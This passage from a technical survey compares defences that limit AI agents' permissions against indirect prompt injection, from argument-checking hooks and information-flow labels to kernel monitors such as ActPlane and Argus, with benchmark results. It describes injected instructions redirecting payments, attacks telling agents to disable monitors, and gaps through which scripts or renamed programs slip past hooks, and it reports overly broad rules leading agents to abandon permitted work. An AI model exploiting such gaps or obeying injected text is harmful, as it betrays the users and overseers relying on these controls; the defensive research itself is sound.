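Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence that asks a model which tools the task needs and removes the rest, without checking the arguments in each call. They found that the simpler defence let more attacks through and that the agent completed fewer tasks with it, because it had to allow or remove each tool as a whole. This result supports Mellafe Zuvic's distinction between offering a tool and authorising a particular use of it.

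### Fixed rules applied to a model's judgements

A model can also describe each call and leave the decision to fixed rules. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses five attributes, each with a short list of permitted values. The attributes cover whether the user wants the action, how clear the request is, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the request and whether the arguments fit the request. The rules then determine the decision from these values. For example, one rule refuses any call whose arguments don't fit, and another refuses a risky call when the request is ambiguous. MetaPermit also refuses the call if the model's output is invalid.

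In an example from Ma and colleagues, Alice asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500. Eve, an attacker, has left a note in the transaction history telling the agent to send her the money instead. Sending money is the right kind of action for this request, so a check on the tool alone would allow either payment. The model should mark Eve's account as a poor fit, and the fixed rule then blocks the transfer. The agent receives an explanation of what was wrong and can then pay Bob.

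The wording of a refusal affects how many tasks an agent completes. In 70 cases chosen because MetaPermit had refused a call, the agent completed 60% of the tasks when it received a specific explanation, 53% with a generic refusal and 50% with no message.

The main experiment combined AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a newer set of longer and more open-ended tasks involving shopping, daily life and the programming site GitHub. AgentDyn includes some useful outside instructions that the agent should follow. Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3-235B. They compared MetaPermit with CaMeL and IPIGuard. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program that outside data cannot redirect. IPIGuard plans the permitted sequence of tools before the agent reads outside material.

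| Defence | Successful attacks, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tasks completed, MiniMax-M2.7 | Successful attacks, Qwen3-235B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 62.8% | 26.5% | 62.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% | 25.8% | 0.5% | 42.2% |
| IPIGuard | 0.9% | 30.3% | 3.1% | 42.0% |
| MetaPermit | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% |

The 0.1% for MetaPermit represents six cases, and no malicious call ran in any of them. Ma and colleagues examined the cases and found that the benchmark had matched text in the model's private reasoning, where the model was rejecting the attack.

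MetaPermit reduced task completion much more on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks than on AgentDojo, a difference the averages don't show. With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit completed 69.4% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 72.0% for an undefended agent. On AgentDyn with Qwen3-235B, completion fell from 45% to 9% for shopping, from 61% to 15% for daily life and from 69% to 19% for GitHub. Ma and colleagues had derived their attributes from AgentDojo's tasks, so AgentDyn is the better test of whether the rules suit unfamiliar work. The results match the prediction that permissions tied to a request become less useful when a task's needs emerge partway through.

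The dinner errand shows why this is difficult. The date appears only in a message returned by a tool, where an attacker's instruction would also appear. MetaPermit tells its model to reject a value found only in outside content unless the original request makes it necessary. This is reasonable, but the model must judge what is necessary, and an open-ended task may contain many values that require this judgment.

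CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. Ma and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 often wrote CaMeL programs that retrieved information and then stopped, so the low score partly reflects this model's difficulty writing the programs CaMeL needs. They cite an earlier result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks.

Ma and colleagues also compared MetaPermit with a direct judge, a model that answered only "permit" or "deny". On matched samples with Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit completed 29.3% of tasks and the direct judge 12.8%, with attack success rates of 0.00% and 0.25%, respectively. With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit completed 45.7% and the direct judge 42.0%, with attack success rates of 0.20% and 0.61%. The prompts in the paper's appendix differ in more than output format, although Ma and colleagues describe that as the only difference. MetaPermit's prompt includes definitions of every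 value and a warning to distrust tool results, while the direct judge's prompt has a short description of two risks. Some of MetaPermit's advantage may therefore come from its better instructions.

Fixed rules improved consistency less than one might expect. Ma and colleagues ran the same 50 queries through each system 20 times. MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the direct judge. The rules always give the same answer for the same attributes, but the model assigned the same attributes in all 20 runs for only 6% of the queries.

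In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave the attribute model 95 malicious calls along with text containing the rules and instructions on how to answer. MetaPermit refused all 95. The text changed some attribute values, most often by making the model rate a risky call as safe (16.8% of cases), but MetaPermit still refused those calls because of their other attributes. An attacker would have to corrupt several judgements at once, which is harder than obtaining one "permit" but not impossible.

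A weaker model also makes the fixed rules less reliable. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, MetaPermit reduced successful attacks from 9.0% to 1.5%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 45.6% to 31.9%. A hook that depends on a model's judgements behaves differently with different models, while one that compares exact values should behave identically with all of them. MetaPermit also needs a model call for each new tool call, and Ma and colleagues list reducing this delay and cost as future work.

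### Rules about where information came from

A rule about a tool call's arguments can limit who receives a message without tracking where its contents came from. In the Slack example, Progent allows any text to be sent to the user's own account. A similar rule for a colleague's account would allow both a harmless summary and a copied bank statement.

Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where information comes from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels information by integrity (whether its source is trusted) and confidentiality (how sensitive it is). According to Shah and Kathrotia, it carries these labels through messages, tool arguments and tool outputs. Before a call runs, code can compare the labels on its arguments with what the tool allows. A rule might block an email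 if untrusted text influenced the choice of recipient, or block a message to an outsider if it contains confidential text.

If the harness relied on labels alone, it would soon have to block the dinner errand, because everything the model produced after the mail search would carry the stranger's label. FIDES reduces this problem by storing some tool results under variable names and showing the model only the names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, so its context stays trusted.

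In the errand, the search results could stay in a variable while a separate model with no tools extracted the date. The main model could then pass the date to the calendar tool without seeing the messages. The date would keep its untrusted label, but a rule could allow an untrusted date as long as the guest list was empty. A stranger's email might still cause a wrong date, but it couldn't add a guest.

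This works when the agent knows in advance what to do with the hidden information. It doesn't help much with Alice's to-do list, because the agent has to read the list to know its next step. Costa and colleagues classify tasks by what they need from untrusted data, to show which tasks each kind of planner can complete under a given security guarantee.

Evidence from related systems suggests that how much these checks reduce task completion depends heavily on the kind of task. Shah and Kathrotia report that RTBAS, which uses a model to estimate which earlier inputs a call depends on, prevented every targeted attack on AgentDojo with a small loss of completed tasks. CaMeL also enforces rules about data flow, and with Qwen3-235B it completed 74% of AgentDojo's office tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests. It failed all the AgentDyn tasks, which shows how much harder the method is to apply when outside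 content legitimately changes the plan.

Labels also have to be accurate from the start. Shi and colleagues point out that FIDES needs someone to assign labels to data sources in advance. The harness then has to preserve those labels whenever it rewrites information. If it summarises trusted and untrusted messages together and gives the summary the lowest trust label, one untrusted email can make the entire history untrusted. If it drops the labels, later checks have no labels to use. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line of text defeated a simple check on where data came from. The fix was to make the harness tie each result to the call that produced it instead of trusting statements in the text.

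### Permissions on an application's own resources

Rules about tools have to be repeated for every tool that reaches the same data. An agent might read a calendar through three functions and a web page, each with its own arguments. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead, so one permission covers all four.

An application first arranges its resources in a hierarchy, which might be years, months and days for a calendar, or folders and files for a file system. A permission combines a place in this hierarchy with an action, such as "read June 2026" or "create an event on 29 June 2026". Permission for a month includes all its days. Separating "create" from "write" lets an agent add an event without being able to change or delete existing ones.

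When the agent makes a request, AC4A calculates what it needs in three steps:

1. A function supplied by the application takes the name of the request and its arguments, and returns the permissions needed. A request for events from 1 to 31 July 2026 needs "read July 2026".
2. Another function subtracts the permissions the user has granted. If the user has granted "read June 2026", all of July remains.
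3. AC4A allows the request only if nothing remains. Otherwise it blocks the request and shows the user what is missing.

The subtraction must never understate what is missing, though it may overstate it and block some legitimate requests. This can be complicated when the same data can be described in several ways. In Sharma and Grossman's credit-card example, a permission can cover the five most recent transactions or all January transactions. A cautious function treats the two as unrelated, even if the same transactions fall under both.

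For the dinner errand, a messaging application could arrange its data by correspondent and month. The user could then grant access to only Maya's recent messages, which no Gmail scope allows, and permission to create an event in the likely month. The group thread would again need its own permission. Inviting guests would too, because it's unclear whether permission to create an event includes permission to invite people.

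Browser pages need a different method, because a click doesn't identify the data it affects. A configuration file for each site links parts of the page to resources and actions. For example, it can link the calendar grid to viewing a certain month and the "Save" button to changing a certain date. The file can take the month from the page, so one entry works as the user moves through the calendar. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers every part the agent has no permission to use, and it checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

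Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet, using GPT-5.4-mini. With permission to read June 2026, the agent could see that month but could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could look at flights but needed separate permissions to book one and to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for both API requests and the browser. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstration shows only that the boundary worked in those cases. It doesn't measure how many tasks an agent would complete or how it would perform under attack.

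AC4A's defaults are weaker for web pages than for programming interfaces. Any page element missing from the configuration file stays visible, on the assumption that most headings, logos and menus are harmless. A site redesign could therefore expose private data without triggering an error message. Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, which shows that outsiders can add support for a site, but they consider maintaining these files the system's most serious practical limitation.

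Broad permissions can also grow as an application changes. If a calendar adds working hours beneath each day in its hierarchy, an existing permission to read a day automatically covers that day's working hours too. Sharma and Grossman present this as a convenience because old permissions keep working, but the user never agreed to share the new information.

AC4A can't yet express conditions such as a $200 purchase limit, which would be simple to write as a rule about a tool call's arguments. Its permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent that receives permission to change one event could later use it to delete another on the same date. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use, though someone would still have to decide when that is appropriate.

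### Short-lived tokens and the limits of a scope

The service that holds the data checks the token, so the token's limits also apply to requests that a hook would miss, such as those from a script the agent has started.

Silverlock recommends issuing a new token for each task and having it expire when the task ends. OAuth's token exchange extension can exchange a broad token for one limited to a particular service, resource or scope, and can record which agent is acting for which person. Another extension, DPoP, ties the token to a secret key. The harness keeps the key and uses it to sign a proof for each request, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

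These measures limit how long a token works and who can use it, but they don't narrow a broad scope. An agent can copy a large mailbox in a few minutes, so a ten-minute token doesn't prevent misuse during the task. DPoP's proof covers the request's method and web address but not its body or the arguments of a tool call. In the dinner errand, the proof would confirm that the key's holder was asking the calendar service to create an event, but it wouldn't cover the guest list.

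An OAuth scope usually grants access to a type of operation, such as "transfer money", while the user wants one operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, describes this mismatch and proposes that a task should authorise only the specific operations it implies. Until services can enforce permissions like that, scopes need to be combined with other controls.

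The table compares what each control could enforce in the dinner errand. The entries follow from the designs and assume accurate rules and labels.

| Limit | Token with a scope | Hook that checks arguments | Information-flow labels | AC4A permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only Maya's messages | No, with Gmail's current scopes | Yes, if the search tool has an argument for the sender | No: labels control what happens after reading | Yes, if the application arranges messages by correspondent |
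| Invite no guests | No | Yes | Partly: labels can keep private text from guests | Only if the application defines inviting as a separate action |
| Keep text from other emails out of the event | No | No: the hook sees the text but not its source | Yes | No |
| End access with the task | Yes, through the token's lifetime | Yes, if the rules belong to the task | No | No: the user has to remove the permission |
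| Cover a script that contacts the service directly | Yes, if the script uses this token | No | No | No, unless the request passes through AC4A |

### Actions that never reach the hook

A hook can check the command that starts a script, but not what the script then does. The hook could inspect the script first, but it would have to predict what the script and any programs it starts will do.

Rules about the text of a command give weak protection because many different commands can have the same effect, and a command's effect can depend on a file the agent wrote earlier. In that case, each call could look acceptable on its own. Aravind accepts this limit, stating that AgentWall's protection weakens if important actions can happen outside the path it monitors.

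How developers install a hook also affects what it covers. Shi and colleagues offer Progent as a proxy, which users can add without changing the agent, or as a library that developers add to the agent's code. The proxy checks calls to outside MCP servers but not calls to tools built into the agent. The library can cover both. A user adding protection to a finished product may therefore leave its built-in tools unchecked.

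Screen control creates a related problem even when every action passes through the harness. When an agent requests a click, the hook receives only the screen coordinates, so it can't distinguish a button labelled "Open" from one labelled "Send". Progent doesn't support such actions, and Shi and colleagues suggest restricting clicks to certain regions of the screen in future. AC4A can distinguish buttons on a web page because it uses the page's structure, but its published design covers browsers, not desktop applications in general.

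Silverlock's network controls would still cover connections from programs the agent starts. They should work independently of the hook, so that a mistake in the harness doesn't also open the network. They don't protect local files, for which a hook needs support from the operating system.

### From benchmarks to real use

AgentDojo can't measure the gap around scripts because its simulated agents act only through the tools the benchmark provides, so a check on those tools covers every action. A low attack success rate therefore shows that the check works well on the calls it receives, but doesn't show that it would receive every important action on someone's laptop.

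The benchmarks also count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, which is narrower than measuring excessive access. An assistant that reads ten years of messages to find one date, with no attacker involved, doesn't count as a failure. In the AgentDojo experiments, Shi and colleagues allowed all the non-sensitive, read-only tools that agents commonly use to gather information. The fall in the attack success rate to 1.0% is therefore good evidence that Progent limits harmful actions, but little evidence of how much private information an agent would read.

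Attack success rates also depend on the model. On the same tasks without a defence, attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases with Qwen3-235B and 2.9% with MiniMax-M2.7. Shi and colleagues found a similar difference on AgentDojo, where the undefended rate was 39.9% for gpt-4o and 6.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Progent reduced the Sonnet 4 rate to 0.5%. A percentage reduction measured on one model may not apply to another, and tests on an older model can overstate how much a defence would help a current one.

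MetaPermit refused all 95 malicious calls, but if the calls were independent, that result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The calls also came from a fixed set of tasks and one style of attack, while a real attacker can keep trying new wording. Results also depend on which attacks researchers count. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different hotel, because a permission system can't distinguish a bad choice from a good one when both are allowed.

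Every case in MetaPermit's main comparison contains an attack, but most ordinary errands don't, so wrongly blocked work may be the more visible problem for most users. A defence that blocks nearly all attacks may still be a poor choice if it stops many legitimate tasks. The right balance depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they could do. One wrong bank transfer could do far more harm than many failed dinner bookings, but the benchmarks weight the two equally.

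## Experiments with operating-system and kernel enforcement

Unlike a harness hook, a check in the operating system's kernel also covers what a script does after it starts. The script has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file or a network connection.

### Accounts, containers, virtual machines and sandboxes

The simplest operating-system boundary is a separate user account for the agent. The kernel then blocks the agent from files the user hasn't shared with it. A separate account usually doesn't restrict network access, so the agent can send anything it can read to any address.

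In the agent features that Microsoft began previewing for Windows 11 in late 2025, an agent gets its own standard account and works in an agent workspace, a second desktop session that runs alongside the user's. The features stay off until an administrator enables them. The separate account lets Windows give the agent different permissions from the user and distinguish their actions in its records. The agent can get access to personal folders such as Documents and Downloads, but an agent that needs one invoice from Downloads can then read everything else there. A messaging program usually keeps its database outside these folders, so an assistant doing the dinner errand would need another way to reach Maya's message.

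A container gives a group of programs its own view of the machine, with its own files, processes and network connections. Linux creates this view with a feature called namespaces. Salaün (2026) notes in *Landlock*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, that namespaces lack fine-grained restrictions because they were not designed for access control. Containers also share the machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose all of them. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it runs its own kernel. The protection either one provides depends heavily on which folders, credentials and connections are shared with it. If the user shares the whole home folder with a virtual machine, an agent inside can read everything in that folder.

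Landlock is a sandbox that a Linux program can apply to itself without administrator rights. The program lists the kinds of access to restrict, followed by exceptions, such as permission to read files in one folder. The kernel refuses all other access of those kinds. Child processes inherit the restrictions and cannot remove them. If a harness applies Landlock to the process that runs a shell command, the limits also cover every program that the command starts. However, Landlock's network rules specify port numbers instead of addresses. Most web services use port 443, so a rule that lets the assistant reach the calendar service also lets it reach almost any other website.

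Another Linux mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls by their number and arguments. It can stop a process from opening any network sockets, but it can't allow access to one file and refuse access to another, because a program passes a file's name as a memory pointer, which a seccomp filter can't follow. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes. Seccomp reduces how much kernel code a program can reach, and developers can combine it with Landlock's control over files.

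The equivalent on the Mac is Seatbelt, Apple's kernel sandbox. A program runs under a profile that sets which files it can read or write and whether it can use the network, and its child processes inherit that profile.

These mechanisms apply fixed rules to resources. None offers a simple way to let an agent use the network only until it reads the message database, because that rule depends on what happened earlier.

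### Kernel hooks

eBPF is a Linux technology that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, without any change to the kernel itself. Faulty kernel code can crash a machine, so a verifier examines each program before it loads. As Galletta (2026) explains in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, the verifier rejects programs that might loop forever, access memory outside their bounds or become too complex. The programs store information between events in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that several programs can share.

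The verifier doesn't check whether a security rule is correct. *KernelScript* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a developer who attaches a program before filling the map it depends on. The kernel accepts the program, which then runs with an empty map. If the map was supposed to list forbidden files, the program wouldn't block any of them.

Where a program attaches determines whether it can refuse an operation. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run just before sensitive operations. In an example from eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, a program runs when a process requests a network socket. The kernel creates the socket if the program returns 0 and refuses if it returns an error. Tracepoints, another common place to attach programs, run after the event and can't refuse it. They are useful for monitoring, which is the purpose of *AgentSight* (2025). Galletta's policy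 language, BPFence, rejects any policy that would require the kernel to deny something it can only observe.

Maps let a kernel rule depend on a sequence of events. Galletta describes an attacker who reads a private login key, connects to another machine and then runs a program. Each step is common in legitimate work, so a rule against any one of them would block too much. BPFence records the first two steps and kills the process if it attempts the third. On Galletta's laptop, opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds. A policy with one clause added 240 nanoseconds and a policy with twenty clauses added 295, because most of the added time went to working out the file's path.

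### Rules that projects write for agents

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what rules people want agents to follow, using 64 popular code repositories with CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md files, which give instructions to coding agents. Models extracted 2,116 statements from these files, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (64%) were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an agent's actions. The rest described the project.

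| What someone would need to check the policy | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style of communication | 17% | Explain a change before making it |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

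The operating system can observe compliance with 83% of these policies, including the 38% that require reading file contents. Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, doesn't inspect file contents, so its hooks can enforce at most 45% of the policies, or 607.

Only 26.4% of the 1,127 observable policies specified all the commands and paths needed to enforce them. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change. Policies that involve several events needed such context most often, in 95% of cases. A fixed set of rules supplied with a sandbox could therefore cover only about a quarter of the observable policies. The sample favoured recent AI-agent projects, so the proportions may differ for assistants that handle mail and calendars.

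### How ActPlane blocks a commit until tests pass

Zheng and colleagues' solution is to have an agent write the rules, since it has already read the project, and have the kernel enforce them. One of their examples concerns a project in the programming language Go. In plain words, the rule is:

    Stop the agent from running "git commit"
    unless "go test" has succeeded since the last change to a Go file.

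A commit saves a set of changes to the project's history. To decide whether to allow one, the kernel has to know which processes belong to the agent and whether the last successful test is still valid. ActPlane keeps track of both:

1. A privileged program loads the rule before the agent starts. When the agent's own program starts, ActPlane attaches a label to its process.
2. The agent opens a shell, which runs a script, which starts other programs. Each process inherits its parent's labels, so the agent's whole process tree carries the label.
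3. A process changes a Go file. ActPlane now treats any earlier test result as out of date.
4. The tests run. If they finish with exit code 0, which means success, ActPlane records that the condition is met. A failed or crashed test doesn't count.
5. A process in the tree starts "git commit". ActPlane checks for the label and for a valid test result. If the test result is missing or out of date, ActPlane kills the process, and the harness passes the rule's explanation to the model.

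The label follows the process tree, so it applies whether the agent runs the commit directly or through a script. The user can still commit from another terminal, where the processes don't carry the agent's label.

ActPlane can "kill" a process after the operation that triggered the rule, "block" an operation before it happens and let the process continue, or "notify" the agent without stopping anything. When a model translated the 607 enforceable policies into ActPlane rules, 66% of the clauses only notified the agent. All the rules compiled, at a cost of about three cents each, but a rule that compiles can still be too broad or too narrow.

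Files and network endpoints carry labels too. If a process reads a file of passwords, it acquires the file's label and passes it to anything it writes. A rule can then refuse network connections from any process with that label. Labels accumulate, so copying the passwords to a new file doesn't remove the label. ActPlane tracks whole processes and files, not individual pieces of text, so such a rule would also block the process from sending unrelated data later.

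In the dinner errand, a label on the message database would spread to the assistant as soon as it read Maya's message. A rule against sending labelled data would then need exceptions for the calendar service and the company that runs the model, because the assistant has to send something to both. The kernel could block a connection to a stranger's server, but it couldn't detect whether the calendar request included a stranger as a guest.

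An agent that writes its own rules could write useless ones, especially after reading malicious text. ActPlane therefore gives priority to rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its child processes but can't remove or weaken the earlier rules. Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for the earlier rules and treat those written during the task as help for an agent that is trying to comply. This partly answers Mellafe Zuvic's objection to policies written by models, as long as the model that writes the first rules hasn't read outside material.

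### ActPlane's results

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 recordings of coding work, 114 with a rule violation and 76 without. Some violations were direct tool calls, and others were inside scripts or hidden in harmless-looking files. The agent then continued for up to five more steps, and a model judged whether it had responded correctly. The table shows the results with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent.

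| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant cases handled correctly, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three systems that check tool calls, and 3.2 times as many as its own engine without explanations. The three systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but scored nearly zero on hidden ones. This supports the prediction that kernel enforcement holds however an agent writes its script. The benchmark deliberately included many hidden violations, though, so the overall ratio would be smaller for an agent that mostly uses ordinary tool calls.

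Most of ActPlane's errors came from translating the policies into rules. Overly broad rules caused 17 of its 18 errors on compliant work. After the translating model revised the rules once using the 28 violations ActPlane had missed, ActPlane caught 26 of them. This shows that the rules can be repaired, but not how the revised rules would perform on new cases.

A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. A model read each task's description and wrote rules before the agent started. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without ActPlane, which prevented the harm in 78 of them (74%). ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. In this benchmark the assigned task itself leads to the harm, so the description often names the file or command that the rules need to cover. The description would not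 include this information for an attack hidden in an email.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed within 8.4%. None of these tests triggered a rule. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger slowdowns for programs that did little except open and read files. ActPlane added 33–61% to their running time in a virtual machine and 137–179% on a physical computer, compared with 12–13% and 36–62% for Cui and colleagues' own monitor. The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which hides the delay added to each file operation. A task that searches millions of files would be closer to Cui and colleagues' tests.

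### Why the reason for a refusal matters

When the kernel blocks an operation, a program normally receives only a general error such as "operation not permitted". An agent can't tell from this whether it broke a rule or found a file with the wrong settings, and it may try to get the same result another way.

ActPlane detected 75.4% of violations without explanations and 77.2% with them, so the explanations hardly changed what the kernel detected. After a detected violation, however, the agent complied in 31.4% of cases without an explanation and 97.7% with one. An explanation can include the next step, such as "run the tests first." The effect on compliance is much larger than the one Ma and colleagues found for MetaPermit's explanations.

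Part of the difference comes from how Zheng and colleagues scored the responses. They told the judging model to count a violation as resolved if the agent learns about it and may try to comply, even if it never finishes the task, which favours a system that gives reasons. Explanations also increased errors on compliant work from 1 to 18. A plausible cause is that a clear message from an overly broad rule leads the agent to abandon something it was allowed to do.

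### Rules based on the user's request

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Argus, a kernel monitor, against instructions hidden in web pages, files and search results. Argus takes the user's request directly from the command line, the terminal or another trusted input, so text from a web page can't be mistaken for the user's request. A model lists the files and websites that the request mentions and what the user wants done with them. Code then discards any listed file or website that doesn't appear in the request. If the user asks for a summary of a report, for example, the agent gets permission to read the report but not to delete it.

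Argus pauses risky operations, such as sending data or changing files outside the working folder, until it has checked them. If the request or the administrator's settings don't clearly allow an operation, a second model judges whether the task needs it. Argus kills only the process responsible for a refused operation, so the agent can try another approach. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session, which limits how often an attacker can probe the rules.

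The experiment covered 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks. Kashyap and colleagues ran each case five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
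| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Most of these averages leave out 15 attacks that told the agent to shut down the monitor. Including them would raise the undefended rate for Opus 4.7 to 19%. None of the 15 disabled Argus with any model.

Task completion fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Kashyap and colleagues also ran CaMeL with GPT-5.1. CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% of attacks and completed 98.2% of tasks. The agent in their benchmark works entirely through shell commands, which suits a kernel monitor.

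The failures followed the pattern theory predicts. With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped every attack that tried to run a malicious command. But 53–80% of attacks that resembled normal file reading, searching or web browsing still succeeded with every model except Opus 4.7. Six further attacks targeted Argus's authorisation rules. Half succeeded with each of the same three models, no fewer than without Argus, though six cases are too few for a reliable rate.

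*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, makes a similar distinction. Because of the semantic gap, it recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop for checks that use more information about the task.

ContractWarden enforces rules set by a person, so it doesn't need a model to judge each operation. The person marks each listed file or folder as allowed, denied or "no egress", which means that a process can read it but can't use the network afterwards. The task can't start until the kernel has these rules. In 19 security tests, each run 30 times, the rules held every time. The tests used scripted programs, so they don't measure how much work an agent could finish. The rules could prevent an agent from finishing a task. In the dinner errand, for example, if the user marked the message database as "no egress", the assistant could read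 Maya's message but then couldn't contact the calendar service.

### Limits of kernel-level interfaces

Kernel enforcement covers only the operations that developers have connected to a hook. ActPlane missed some harms because they happened inside another service, such as a change to a database, where its hooks couldn't observe them. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding hooks that understand these services' protocols. Coverage can also have gaps on the user's own machine. Cui and colleagues found that ActPlane checked when a program opened a connection but not when it later sent data through it, so ContractWarden checks both. The missing check was one reason ActPlane passed only 9 of their 19 tests, although they designed the tests around ContractWarden's goals.

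Rules based on names can miss equivalent operations. The commit rule matches the program name "git", so a different program could make commits without triggering it. That program's file changes and network connections would still be visible, and a rule based on them would cover more programs but might also block legitimate work. A file can also have several names, so BPFence, ContractWarden and Argus match the kernel's own identifier for the file instead.

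ActPlane's hooks can show that a program wrote to a file, but not whether the new contents are correct. Zheng and colleagues leave rules about correctness to tools that analyse code. Encryption hides the contents of most network requests from the kernel. Argus attaches to the software library that encrypts an agent's requests to its model, so it can read them before they are encrypted. This doesn't work for programs with encryption built in, so for those Argus relies only on the user's original input.

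Monitors can lose events when a busy system produces records faster than they can process them. Galletta's proof that BPFence catches every violation assumes that BPFence receives all relevant events. Argus refuses any risky operation it can't record, so overloading the monitor doesn't let the operation through. ContractWarden makes its decisions separately from its log, so its rules still hold under heavy load. The log may have gaps, but ContractWarden counts the lost records.

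The monitor itself needs extensive privileges, since only privileged users can attach a program to these hooks, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks how agents' processes use files, assumes that the kernel, the verifier and the program that loads the monitor are trustworthy. An error in any of them could affect the whole machine, and an agent with administrator rights might be able to turn the monitor off. *ClawLess* (2026) cautiously assumes that agents will eventually turn malicious and can attack any security mechanism. Argus reduces the risk of tampering by running its monitor under a separate account and denying the agent the privileges needed to interfere with it. Landlock does not require special privileges because a program can use it only to restrict itself further.

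Protection also varies between systems. Landlock gained the ability to restrict TCP connections, which most web traffic uses, in version 4 of its interface, and UDP traffic in version 10. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protections the kernel supports, and the sample code continues without a sandbox if Landlock is missing. This keeps software working on older machines, but the same settings can give two users different boundaries. ContractWarden doesn't start the task if any part of its setup fails. Argus runs only on Linux, because Kashyap and colleagues found no comparable interface on macOS, and eBPF for Windows lacked features they needed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the Macs and Windows PCs on which many people keep their messages.

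## Tests of permission boundaries in released coding agents

A research prototype can show that a permission boundary is possible, but most people use released products, whose defaults may be quite different. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published tests of three terminal-based coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They examined where each product enforces its limits, who can write the records it relies on, and what authority an agent passes to the helpers it starts.

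### The map of 116 mechanisms

Before looking at any agent, Li and colleagues listed 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in 19 groups such as files, networking and identity. A list built from known attacks would leave out protections that nobody had thought to add to agents. They then looked for an equivalent of each mechanism in research from 2022 to 2026, and in the documentation and any public source code of five products: the three coding agents plus OpenHands and AutoGPT. They used Anderson's criteria to decide whether an existing protection counted as enforced.

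| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over intact | 11 | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | Reading a file |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model or covers only one path | A path check in the file tool that doesn't apply to the shell |
| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no equivalent | A memory limit for each task |
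| Changed | 14 | The function exists but behaves differently | An activity record that the agent can rewrite |

Nine of the 116 also involve a problem that operating systems don't have, such as an agent wasting tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which uses up computing capacity and money.

Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four act between the agent and the computer, so none separates one part of an agent from another. The missing mechanisms include all six limits on resource use and nine of the 12 file mechanisms.

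The totals are weaker evidence than the experiments. Li and colleagues reached 84 of the verdicts by their own analysis. They tested 25 mechanisms and relied on published work for ten, including three they also tested. "Missing" means they found no equivalent, though one may exist. A missing debugger also counts as much as a missing audit trail in the totals.

### How the experiments worked

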